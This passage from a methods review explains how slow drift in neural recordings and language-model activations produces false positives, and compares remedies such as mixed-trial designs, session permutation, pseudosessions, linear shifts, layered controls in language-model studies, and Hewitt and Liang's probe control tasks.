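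Their other remedy is to change the experiment by mixing the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, instead of keeping them fixed for a block, and marking each combination with a cue. After the animal has learned the cues, the analyst regresses spike counts on the reward probabilities. In simulations, this classified 59 per cent of action-value neurons and only 8.5 per cent of random-walk neurons as representing action value. The regression has to use the probabilities because the estimated action values still change slowly when the trials are mixed.

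Neither remedy alone shows which of several related labels a neuron encodes. The standard regression still classified 38 per cent of simulated neurons that followed the animal's probability of choosing an action, and did not drift independently, as action-value neurons. That probability depends on which action has been rewarded more, so it correlates with both action values. To distinguish choice-probability neurons from action-value neurons, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein required each neuron to correlate with both the sum and the difference of the reward probabilities. When combined with mixed trials, this test selected 32 per cent of action-value neurons and 5 per cent of choice-probability neurons.

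### Treating a whole session as one observation

Harris gives these remedies a more general basis. Let x be the entire history of neural activity in a session and y the entire history of the label. The two are unrelated if P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) over repeated sessions. This definition allows each history to be arbitrarily smooth, and it counts each session as one observation, however many time steps the session contains.

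Harris simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials, with labels unrelated to their activity. The table shows how often several methods found a relationship. In the cross-validation and forecasting rows, a method found a relationship if the neurons improved predictions on held-out trials.

| Method | Label that switches in blocks | Label that drifts continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
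| Cross-validation on random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Forecasting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Conservative linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Testing on held-out steps therefore does not prevent false positives if those steps come from the same trajectory. Harris also found that circular shifts and phase randomisation inflate false positives, because a mismatch between the start and end of the series makes the surrogates worse than the original at predicting the label.

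Two methods gave valid p-values in all the simulations where activity and labels were unrelated. If the experimenter generated the label by a known random rule, the analyst can use the same rule to generate new label histories, as with the redrawn switch point above. Harris calls these pseudosessions. Otherwise, the analyst can exchange entire label histories between sessions, which is called session permutation. The statistic is then the sum of the associations within each session, and S sessions allow S! ways to pair activity with labels. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. Four sessions allow 24, so the minimum p-value is 0.042.

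The linear shift needs only one session, but one of the two series must be stationary. The analyst takes the middle of the label history and compares it with the simultaneous activity and with activity from up to N steps earlier or later, without wrapping the ends around. With N = 19, the conservative version rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level only if the simultaneous activity fits better than all 38 shifted segments. In Harris's simulations where labels and activity were related, it detected the relationship for every label that switched in blocks and for 89 per cent of those that drifted.

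Session permutation can still detect relationships unrelated to moment-to-moment encoding. Harris gives the example of an animal whose performance and recording quality both decline across sessions. Pseudosessions avoid this problem, but they require labels that don't depend on the subject's earlier behaviour. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes a version for experiments where the labels do depend on it. A similar version would be needed for a conversation in which the next prompt depends on a language model's last reply.

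Session permutation could be applied to sentence labels in reasoning traces by treating each trace as a session. Many traces run from a problem to its answer, so labels from another trace will fit fairly well. The test then measures how much better a trace's own labels fit. Traces also differ in length, so it would be better to exchange labels between traces of similar length.

### A reply from the action-value researchers

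Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) answered the criticism in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing recordings from their earlier studies, including 383 sessions in which 27 rats chose between two arms of a maze. Session permutation lowered the fraction of action-value neurons, but the fraction stayed above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

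They argue that session permutation may even be too strict for their task. The better arm changed at the start of each block of about 40 trials, so the action values in one session often resembled those in another or their mirror image. Action values from a different session could therefore fit a real action-value neuron well.

Shin and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated neurons that did not encode value. Within-block shuffling still wrongly identified too many as encoding it, while session permutation, pseudosessions and phase randomisation each identified about 5 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The result for phase randomisation conflicts with Harris's, probably because the simulated neurons drifted differently. In their simulation of action-value tests, Shin and colleagues set each firing rate to 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, so the correlation between a neuron's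 rates falls to 0.11 after ten trials and almost to zero after a block, whereas Harris's neurons drifted throughout the session.

Shin and colleagues matched their simulation to the correlation between adjacent trials in the recordings. But a weak drift lasting the whole session can produce the same correlation, so the match doesn't show that phase randomisation was safe for these data. Their session-permutation result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the simulated drift.

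The binomial test used on the fractions is still a problem because it assumes that neurons are independent. The 2,613 neurons in the action-value analysis came from 383 sessions, an average of nearly seven per session, and neurons recorded together share the same labels and may share the same drift. Exchanging labels between sessions for all the neurons at once, and recomputing the fraction each time, would preserve that dependence.

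### Combining controls in two studies of language models

Two 2026 studies of language models use several controls together. Jia varied the features that predict brain recordings. *Learning to Read Out* mostly tests probes fitted to a model's activations or weights.

| Study | Control | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Jia | Random features with the same number of dimensions | Any set of predictors that large would do |
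| Jia | Random features with matched autocorrelation | Slow change is enough |
| Jia | Circular shifts | The right features at the wrong times are enough |
| Jia | Shuffled tokens, or shuffled blocks within a story | The order of the text does not matter |
| Jia | Context reset at each sentence, or reversed | Earlier context in its real order does not matter |
| Jia | Permuted layer labels | Any layer would do |
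| *Learning to Read Out* | Shuffled labels | The probing procedure scores well on arbitrary labels |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Random Gaussian features | The classifier can fit unrelated inputs |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Probe at training step 0 | The information was there before training |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Probe on the prompt's tokens alone | Surface features are enough |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Word labels shuffled among words of similar frequency, length and type | Those properties reveal the category |

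In Jia's study, 67 combinations beat their strongest control, and none of them came from the one dataset recorded with magnetic sensors outside the head. The strongest controls were most often circular shifts and random features with matched autocorrelation, so timing and slow change were the hardest explanations to exclude.

Comparing the real features with the strongest of many controls also puts them at a disadvantage. If the real features and nine controls were equally good and their scores independent, the real features would score highest only 10 per cent of the time, and their average lead over the best control would be negative. Jia's average leads for the three datasets were negative, between −0.044 and −0.067, but this alone does not show that the language model's features were worse than any particular control.

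Comparisons with one type of control at a time are easier to interpret. Of the five types Jia plots, only circular shifts scored lower on average than the real features, by 0.0023. So the language models predicted brain activity no better, on average, than random features of the same size or smoothness. Jia also added artificial signals to simulated brain data, and the analysis recovered them once they were strong enough. The method can therefore detect some signals, but the strength it needed cannot be converted to the scale of real brain signals.

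*Learning to Read Out* studies the unembedding matrix, or readout, which converts a language model's last hidden state into a score for each next token. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a hidden state from early in Pythia-1B's training favoured "is" under the readout from the same point in training, but "are" under the readout from the end of training. The hidden state therefore already contained information that the early readout did not use correctly. More generally, probes could identify whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's outputs reflected it.

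Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on the main tasks, where guessing gives 0.5. This makes it unlikely that the procedure produced the high scores, but it cannot rule out a surface cue, because shuffling breaks the label's link to every cue at once. The probe on the prompt's tokens addresses surface cues. For most tasks, the study also kept prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names in the same cross-validation fold, so the probe could not score well by remembering them. This grouping follows the same principle as permuting labels by whole prompt.

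The study used circular shifts to date a reorganisation of the readout. It tracked six measures of change and shifted each independently in time. The unshifted measures coincided most strongly between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through Pythia's training. The shifts rule out a chance alignment of unrelated measures, but all six describe the same matrix, so they would tend to change together whatever the cause.

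### Control tasks and what a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also used random labels, but to measure the probe's capacity. In a control task, each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. If "cat" is in group A in the training sentences, it is also in group A in the test sentences. A probe can therefore do well by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

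Shuffling the labels of individual tokens prevents this memorisation, because "cat" may be in group A in one sentence and group B in the next. Suppose there are two groups and 90 per cent of test words also appeared in training. A probe that memorised a label for every training word would score about 95 per cent on the control task and 50 per cent on shuffled labels. The high control score would show that the probe could have learned the real labels from word identity, even if the network did not organise words by those labels. It would not show that the real labels were unrelated to the activations.

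Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, than on the second, but considerably more selective on the second.

An analyst could run a control task on any embedding fitted with word labels, such as a label-guided CEBRA plot. The analyst would give each word a fixed random label, refit the embedding, and check how well it separates the random labels in new sentences. If it separated them almost as well as real categories, the clusters in the original plot could come from the encoder memorising individual words.
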